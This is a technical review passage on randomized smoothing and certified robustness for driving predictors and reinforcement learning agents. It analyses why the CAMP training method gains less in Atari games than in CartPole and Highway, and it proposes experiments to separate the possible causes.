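Self-driving cars also need to predict where other vehicles will go, and a wrong prediction can lead to a bad decision even if the driving agent itself is robust. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether smoothing helps with this task. The adversary is another driver who changes course slightly to mislead the predictor. The altered path must be one a real car could drive, and it can deviate from the original by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

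The defence makes 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's recent path, predicts its future path from each and averages the predictions. One version adds noise to the positions, while the other adds it to control inputs, such as acceleration, and recomputes the path, which avoids impossibly sharp turns. Schumann and colleagues tested both versions on two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, using the L-GAP dataset of left turns in a driving simulator and the rounD dataset of recordings from German roundabouts.

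The table shows the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, with noise equivalent to 0.25 metres. For each predictor and dataset, it uses the smoothing version with the lowest error at this noise level under the 1-metre attack.

| Dataset and predictor | Noise added to | No attack, without → with smoothing | 1 m attack, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | Positions, in testing only | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
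| L-GAP, ADAPT | Controls, in testing only | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | Controls, in training and testing | 0.12 → 0.38 | 6.34 → 1.10 |
| rounD, ADAPT | Controls, in testing only | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

The largest gain and the largest loss of accuracy both occurred with Trajectron++ on the roundabouts, where smoothing cut its error under attack by more than four fifths but tripled its error in normal traffic. A poor choice of noise could also make the attack more harmful. When the researchers added control noise equivalent to 1 metre only during testing, the same predictor's error under the 0.25-metre attack rose from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

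These errors were measured under particular attacks and are not certified limits. The attacks appear, from the description of the method, to have targeted the predictors without smoothing. If so, an attack that accounts for the averaging could do more damage. The experiment's perturbations do have a clear physical meaning, and its noise is at most 1 metre, compared with at least 80 metres along the road in the Highway certificates under the default scaling. But a certificate for altered observations would not cover this adversary, because a car that really changes course also changes the true state of the traffic.

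Averaging can fail when two different predictions are both sensible. If a vehicle at a junction may either turn now or wait, the average prediction has it creeping halfway into the turn, which neither prediction contained. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) groups similar predictions, discards outliers within each group and averages the rest of that group. The method then picks one group at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen.

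Its certificate gives a region for each manoeuvre and a lower bound on the probability that the final prediction falls in one of these regions. The proof uses the same shift formula as policy smoothing. For example, if 60% of the noisy predictions are "turn now", an attack of size 0.5σ can move that share anywhere between 40% and 77%. The regions can therefore remain valid even when the attack changes which manoeuvre is more likely.

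On driving-simulator data, the predicted distributions were on average 27% closer to the true ones, in Wasserstein distance, than those from an earlier smoothing method. Figueiredo and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning controller for a quadrotor drone that could fly around obstacles by different routes. In the drone test, grouping reduced the collision rate by 90% compared with earlier smoothing. A DQN with local smoothing avoids this averaging problem because it always takes one of its listed actions. Noise could still make a policy-smoothed driving agent move left at one decision and right at the next.

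### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. An attacked input can also have a certificate, so a certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input.

Suppose the car ahead is 40 metres away, and an adversary makes it appear 120 metres away, a change of 0.4 under Highway's default scaling. The agent speeds up, and a certifier correctly finds that it would do the same for any observation within 0.3 of the one it received. The true observation is 0.4 away, so the agent might have braked without the attack. If the certified radius were 0.5 and the adversary could change the observation by at most 0.4, the agent would have sped up without the attack too, whether or not that was wise. A certificate computed while driving is therefore useful only with a trustworthy limit on the size of the attack.

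Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing which perturbations cannot succeed. An adversary that knew the radius at every decision could save its budget for when a small change is enough. They therefore recommend that only people with trusted access to a model see its certificates. In their view, the only thing operators can reliably learn from certification at present is that some inputs have no certificate, which can serve as a warning.

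This argument is weaker against certified returns. The certifier computes them before deployment, from simulated drives with unaltered observations and true rewards. The bound already allows for attacks within the budget, and an adversary can learn little about when to attack from a single figure for the whole drive. However, the guarantee carries over to real roads only if traffic there behaves as it did in the simulator.

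A safety certificate from TASC has the same advantage when the search starts from a known scene in a simulator. If a car ran the search while driving, it would have to take the starting scene from its sensors, whose readings the adversary might already have altered.

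## Why the gains are smaller in Atari

The same formula certifies agents trained with CAMP and agents trained with Gaussian noise, so CAMP can improve the certificates only by making an agent play better or more reliably under noise. It did this in CartPole and Highway but barely in Atari. Because the formula is shared, weak certificates in Atari would not explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues list CAMP's smaller gains in environments with high-dimensional visual observations as a limitation and suggest that a different training schedule might help in Atari, but they test neither idea. Their set-up and related work suggest other explanations, such as noise that a network can average out or Q-values that are too small for CAMP's imitation loss.

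### Input size

For given returns under noise, the certificate depends on τ/σ and not on the number of pixels, because an attack moves an observation in one direction and only the noise in that direction matters. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) states the comparison for a space of any finite dimension, and it again depends only on the distance relative to σ.

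Input size can still affect how much noise an agent tolerates, but extra pixels may help. Suppose a screen's resolution doubles in each direction, so four pixels replace each old one. A network that averages each group of four recovers the old picture with half the noise. It can therefore tolerate twice the σ, which doubles its certified budget. Brightening the whole screen by one grey level also has twice the l2 norm at the new resolution, so the guarantee against that change stays the same.

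Tolerance also varies between games with the same number of pixels, so the content of a frame can matter as much as its size. In the CROP tests, some agents tolerated far more noise in Freeway than in Pong. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues found similar variation among photographs of the same size.

The same l2 budget τ allows a smaller change to each number in a larger observation. An attacker who spreads τ evenly changes each number in a CartPole observation by τ/2, but each pixel in an Atari frame by only τ/84. The difference grows if the guarantee has to cover a change of the same size in every number at every step, which is an l∞ guarantee for the episode. The certifier then divides the l2 budget by the square root of the number of values in the episode. That square root is about 28 for 200 steps of CartPole and 1,328 for 250 Atari frames.

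Gaussian smoothing cannot avoid this loss without further information about the agent. Its bound is exact for an agent that fails when the observation crosses a flat boundary. If that boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which all d numbers change equally, changing each number by just over τ/√d crosses it. For any lp norm with p above 2, the divisor is d^(1/2 − 1/p), which also grows with d. Wang and colleagues cite *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi, among the papers that identify or address such limits.

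These limits cannot explain CAMP's smaller gains, because the CAMP comparison uses l2 budgets, and converting them to l∞ would divide both agents' budgets by the same number.

Unlike CartPole readings, pixels also have a fixed range. Gaussian noise pushes a black pixel below zero about half the time. Khilji and colleagues show that clipping the pixel back to zero keeps the certificate valid, because the same rule applies to attacked and unattacked frames. Discarding every noisy frame with an out-of-range pixel would also be valid, because the allowed frames form a convex set (any weighted average of two allowed frames is also allowed). But a frame with only 20 black pixels would be kept in less than one in a million draws.

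Discarding noisy copies just because the network is unsure about them is unsafe. Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten and "up" gets 90% of the remaining votes. "Up" then has only 9% of all draws, which is the figure the ordinary smoothing formula needs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Khilji and colleagues tested a filter that kept only confident predictions. At a radius of 0.5, the formula applied to the counted votes reported 60% of images as certified, while a valid calculation certified 32%. Ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 39%. In a separate test, they confirmed that the label changed inside the reported radius for 12 of 128 images. A DQN that ignored unclear copies of an Atari frame when voting would have the same problem.

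### Noise that a network can average out

If a Gaussian-trained agent already plays almost as well with noise as without it, CAMP has little left to improve. This is plausible in Atari because an object covers several pixels, and averaging over them reduces the noise. Suppose an object covers four pixels and is 100 grey levels brighter than its background. Noise of σ = 12.75 averaged over four pixels has a standard deviation of 6.4 levels. The largest of 7,000 such averages across the screen would typically be about 25 levels, or about 50 if σ = 25.5. Both are well below 100, so a network could still find the object.

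CartPole is much harder than Atari under noise because each observation contains only one reading of the pole's angle, so the agent cannot average out the noise within it. Agents trained with Gaussian noise still fail often in CartPole, which leaves a better method more room to improve.

Ordinary training does not teach Atari networks to ignore noise. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the observations of trained agents, and the agents' scores fell. DQN and similar agents lost a larger share of their scores than agents that learn a policy directly, although they also started from higher scores. None of these agents had trained with noise, so the result does not show how much of the loss training with Gaussian noise would recover.

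The CAMP certificates partly explain the smaller gains. At a budget of zero, the certified return is the noisy return minus a correction for sampling error. Wang and colleagues saw the clearest gains in Pong and Freeway only at budgets above zero, so CAMP and Gaussian training probably had similar average returns under noise in those games. In Bank Heist, the clear gains start at a budget of zero, so CAMP played better under noise and Gaussian training had left room for improvement.

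Similar noisy returns in Pong and Freeway could mean that both methods were close to the best possible play, or that both had plateaued below it. Even when an agent plays almost perfectly, its certificate can still improve a lot, as the table shows for one round of Pong.

| Win rate under noise | Guaranteed at τ = σ | Guaranteed at τ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
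| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

If CAMP had raised the win rate from 95% to 99%, the guarantee at τ = 2σ would have risen from 0.36 to 0.63. The slight gains in Pong therefore suggest that CAMP changed the win rate by only one or two percentage points.

Pong may limit how often any agent can win. Without noise, CAMP and Gaussian training reached win rates of 0.91 and 0.90. If no agent can do much better than 0.91 in this version of the game, no training method can certify a win rate above about 0.63 at τ = σ. The 250-frame limit could cause such a ceiling by ending some rounds before anyone scores, and so could random repetition of the agent's last action. The simulators' version numbers imply that Pong and Freeway (v0) used random repetition, while Bank Heist (v4), where CAMP gained more clearly, did not.

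### Short games and small scores

The contrast comes partly from how gains are measured. CAMP doubled the certified return in Cartpole-5 at one noise level, but no method could double a Freeway return of 3 if the best agents score 4. It may be fairer to measure gains by the share of the remaining distance to the best return that a method covers. An increase from 60 to 120 steps in CartPole covers 43% of the distance to 200, while an increase from 3.4 to 3.7 points in Freeway covers 50% of the distance to 4, although it would look small on a chart.

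CartPole gives an agent many more chances to fail outright than the Atari games do, even though its episodes are slightly shorter (200 steps, compared with 250 Atari frames). Suppose the pole has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step. The agent then survives for 126 steps on average, and halving the chance raises this to 157, a gain of 25%. A Pong agent that has to return the ball twice and misses 5% of the time wins 90% of its rounds. Halving its miss rate raises this to 95%, a gain of only 5%. Highway resembles CartPole because a crash ends the drive, whereas a collision in Freeway only delays the agent.

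This would explain a small gain in the ordinary return, but the certificate magnifies such gains, as the table for Pong shows. An agent that missed half as often would have had a clear lead in the certified results, so CAMP probably did not reduce errors as much in Pong as in CartPole.

### Actions with the same effect

CAMP widens the gap between the two highest Q-values, even if both actions do the same thing. Pong's six actions amount to up, down and stay, each with and without the fire button. Suppose "up" and "up with fire" both have a Q-value of 0.9 and "down" has 0.3. Switching between the first two is harmless, but CAMP's hinge loss pushes their values apart. It does not lower the value of "down" until that of "up with fire" has fallen below 0.3, although raising the value of "up" also increases its lead over "down".

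The number of actions predicts the gains poorly. Freeway has only three actions and no duplicates, yet CAMP improved its certificates only slightly. Bank Heist has 18 actions, and CAMP's lead under attack was clearer there than in the other two Atari games. Actions with nearly equal values are also common in CartPole, where the agent can correct a single wrong push at the next step.

Wang and colleagues state that CAMP scales to large action spaces because the hinge loss needs only the top two Q-values and the imitation loss can handle many categories. This argument is about computation and does not show that widening the gap between the top two Q-values is equally useful when several actions have nearly the same effect.

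### Imitating a network that has stopped learning

In CartPole and Highway, CAMP's primary network imitates a reference network that is still learning. In Atari, the primary network starts as a copy of a fully trained reference network, which then stays fixed. Wang and colleagues did this because training was more stable when imitation began late. They suggest that starting from earlier saved versions of the reference network might give better results.

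A fixed reference could limit the gains because it keeps making the same mistakes. The copy starts with those mistakes, and the imitation loss discourages it from correcting them. A reference that is still learning makes different mistakes at different times, so a network that imitates it throughout training may average some of them out. This could also explain why CAMP beats Gaussian training in CartPole, even though its reference network learns from the Gaussian training loss. The CAMP experiments do not test this conjecture.

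The amount of training also differed. According to the published settings, the CartPole networks received up to 250,000 updates with 1,024 examples each, or 256 million examples in total. The primary network in Atari received about as many updates, but with only 32 examples each, or 8 million in total. It also has about 1.7 million weights, compared with roughly 70,000 in CartPole.

A small batch also lowers CAMP's target Q-gap, η, because η is the range of Q-values in the batch. If Q-values followed a bell curve, this range would average about 4 standard deviations for 32 values and 6.5 for 1,024.

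Training for longer with the same fixed reference would probably not help much. In Pong and Freeway, the primary network's return dropped when CAMP training began, recovered within 200,000 steps and settled by 1 million. The schedule also cannot fully explain the smaller gains, because Bank Heist used the same schedule and CAMP did better there.

### Q-values on a small scale

The imitation loss may work poorly in games with small scores. It compares the two networks' softmax probabilities, which depend on the absolute differences between Q-values. In CartPole, softmax turns Q-values of 50 and 30 into probabilities of almost 100% and 0%, which gives the primary network a clear signal about which action to choose.

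In one-round Pong, a win earns 1 point, so accurate Q-values lie between 0 and 1. Even if one action certainly wins and the other five certainly lose, the winning action's softmax share is only 35%. If the best action has a value of 0.9 and the others 0.8, the best action's share is 18% and each of the others gets 16%. The primary network can almost match these shares without learning which action is best. It starts as a copy of the reference network, but as the hinge loss changes its Q-values, the imitation loss does little to preserve the correct ranking of actions.

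Bank Heist fits this explanation if the network receives the game's full rewards, since undefended agents in other tests scored more than 1,300 points in longer games. Many DQN implementations clip rewards to between −1 and 1, which would remove this advantage. Highway is a partial counterexample because CAMP's gains were large there, even though its Q-values cannot exceed 5 with a discount factor of 0.8. But a crash can lose the agent several points of future reward, so the shares can still be clear when the choice matters most.

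This explanation is an inference from the loss function, and CAMP's published results do not test it. They compare values of λ, the weight of the hinge loss, only for CartPole. The best λ for Pong could be very different because the imitation loss is much weaker there.

### Q-gap measurements in CartPole

Wang and colleagues attribute CAMP's better certificates to wider Q-gaps, which make actions harder to change. Evidence that the gaps widened in CartPole but not in Atari would help explain the smaller gains in Atari, but they measured Q-gaps only in CartPole and reported only the smallest gap in 10,000 games. Those games contain up to 2 million decisions, so the smallest gap reflects one near-tie and is weak evidence about the others.

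The minimum gap did not increase with λ, the weight on the hinge loss. In 11 of 12 combinations of noise level and number of frames, it was smallest at λ = 16, the strongest of the four settings measured. If the minimum gap were a good measure of what the hinge loss does, a larger λ should have increased it.

Rounding may explain much of the difference between the Gaussian-trained agents' minimum gaps of zero and CAMP's tiny positive ones. Neural networks usually store numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. In this format, two different Q-values between 32 and 64 differ by at least 0.0000038, so rounding turns a smaller gap into either zero or that value. Of the 48 minimum gaps for CAMP, 34 are below 0.0000038.

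A Gaussian-trained agent's Q-values have to match real returns, but CAMP's outputs can be close to zero, where 32-bit numbers can represent much finer differences. Some of the recorded gaps are so small that the two Q-values must have been below about 0.03. A fair comparison would divide each gap by the range of that network's Q-values and report typical gaps as well as the smallest, especially at moments when a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

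### Too many differences at once

The environments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause from the published results. The table lists the main differences in the CAMP experiments, with values calculated from the settings where necessary.

| Setting | CartPole | Highway | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Positions, angles and speeds | Positions and speeds | Pixels |
| Network | Two hidden layers | Two hidden layers | Three convolutional layers and one hidden layer |
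| Examples per update | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Stored experience | At least 500 episodes | At least 500 drives | At least 40 episodes |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Reference network | Still learning | Still learning | Fully trained and fixed |
| Noise levels certified | Five, from 0.2 to 1.0 | Five, from 0.4 to 2.0 | Two, 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Correction for sampling error | Clopper-Pearson | DKW | Clopper-Pearson in Pong, DKW in the others |

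Highway and CartPole, the two environments with large gains, use the same input type (numbers rather than images), kind of network, batch size and training schedule. All four change together in Atari, so the Highway results do not help to separate the effect of images from the effect of the type of game.

The Atari tests also covered few noise levels, so they could have missed a larger gain, perhaps at stronger noise. In Cartpole-5, tests at only σ = 0.2 and 1.0 would have missed the doubling at σ = 0.4.

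The correction for sampling error matters less. Suppose one agent reaches a certain score in 97% of noisy games and another in 99.9%. At τ = σ, the second agent's certified probability of reaching that score is 17 percentage points higher than the first's with the Clopper-Pearson method, and 12 points higher with the DKW inequality. The DKW inequality could therefore make a gain in Freeway and Bank Heist look smaller, but the gains in Highway were large even with it.

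### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would change one setting and compare CAMP with Gaussian training again. CAMP's published results do not include the following tests.

| Experiment | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Highway from images | Image input | CAMP's lead shrinks |
| Pong from the positions of the ball and paddles | Image input | CAMP's lead grows |
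| CartPole with a fixed, fully trained reference network | Training schedule | CAMP's lead shrinks |
| Pong with a reference network that is still learning | Training schedule | CAMP's lead grows |
| Atari with σ above 0.1 | Noise that is easy to average out | CAMP's lead grows |
| Pong with only up, down and stay | Actions with the same effect | CAMP's lead grows |
| Pong with Q-values multiplied by a constant before the softmax | Small Q-values | CAMP's lead grows |

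If the Highway agent used images, its input would be about as large as Atari's. Four of the 128 × 64 grey images in the simulator's documentation contain 32,768 numbers, compared with 28,224 in Atari. The road, traffic and rewards would stay the same, but the agent would need a convolutional network. A second test should therefore give that type of network a simple picture of the original table. If CAMP's lead shrank in both tests, the network would be a more likely cause than the driving images.

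Using the same σ for a car's position and for a pixel would also change how much the noise harms the agent, because a σ of 0.4 means something different for each. It would be better to choose σ so that the Gaussian-trained agent loses the same share of its noise-free return in each version, for example one quarter. The tests would then compare CAMP's gains where it has similar room for improvement.

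As non-visual input for Atari agents, object positions would make a clearer comparison with CartPole and Highway than the game's memory would. Everett and colleagues have already shown that a program can find the ball in each frame of Pong. According to Such and colleagues, the 1,024 bits of memory contain the complete state of an Atari game. But Gaussian noise is hard to interpret there, because one part of the memory may hold an object's position and another a timer or a score.

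The test that needs the least compute is to use the Atari schedule in CartPole. CAMP took less than one GPU hour to train a Cartpole-5 agent, so training five agents at each of the five noise levels would take about a day on one graphics card, less time than training a single agent in Pong or Freeway. If a fixed reference network removed most of CAMP's lead in CartPole, it would be worth training an Atari agent whose reference network is still learning.
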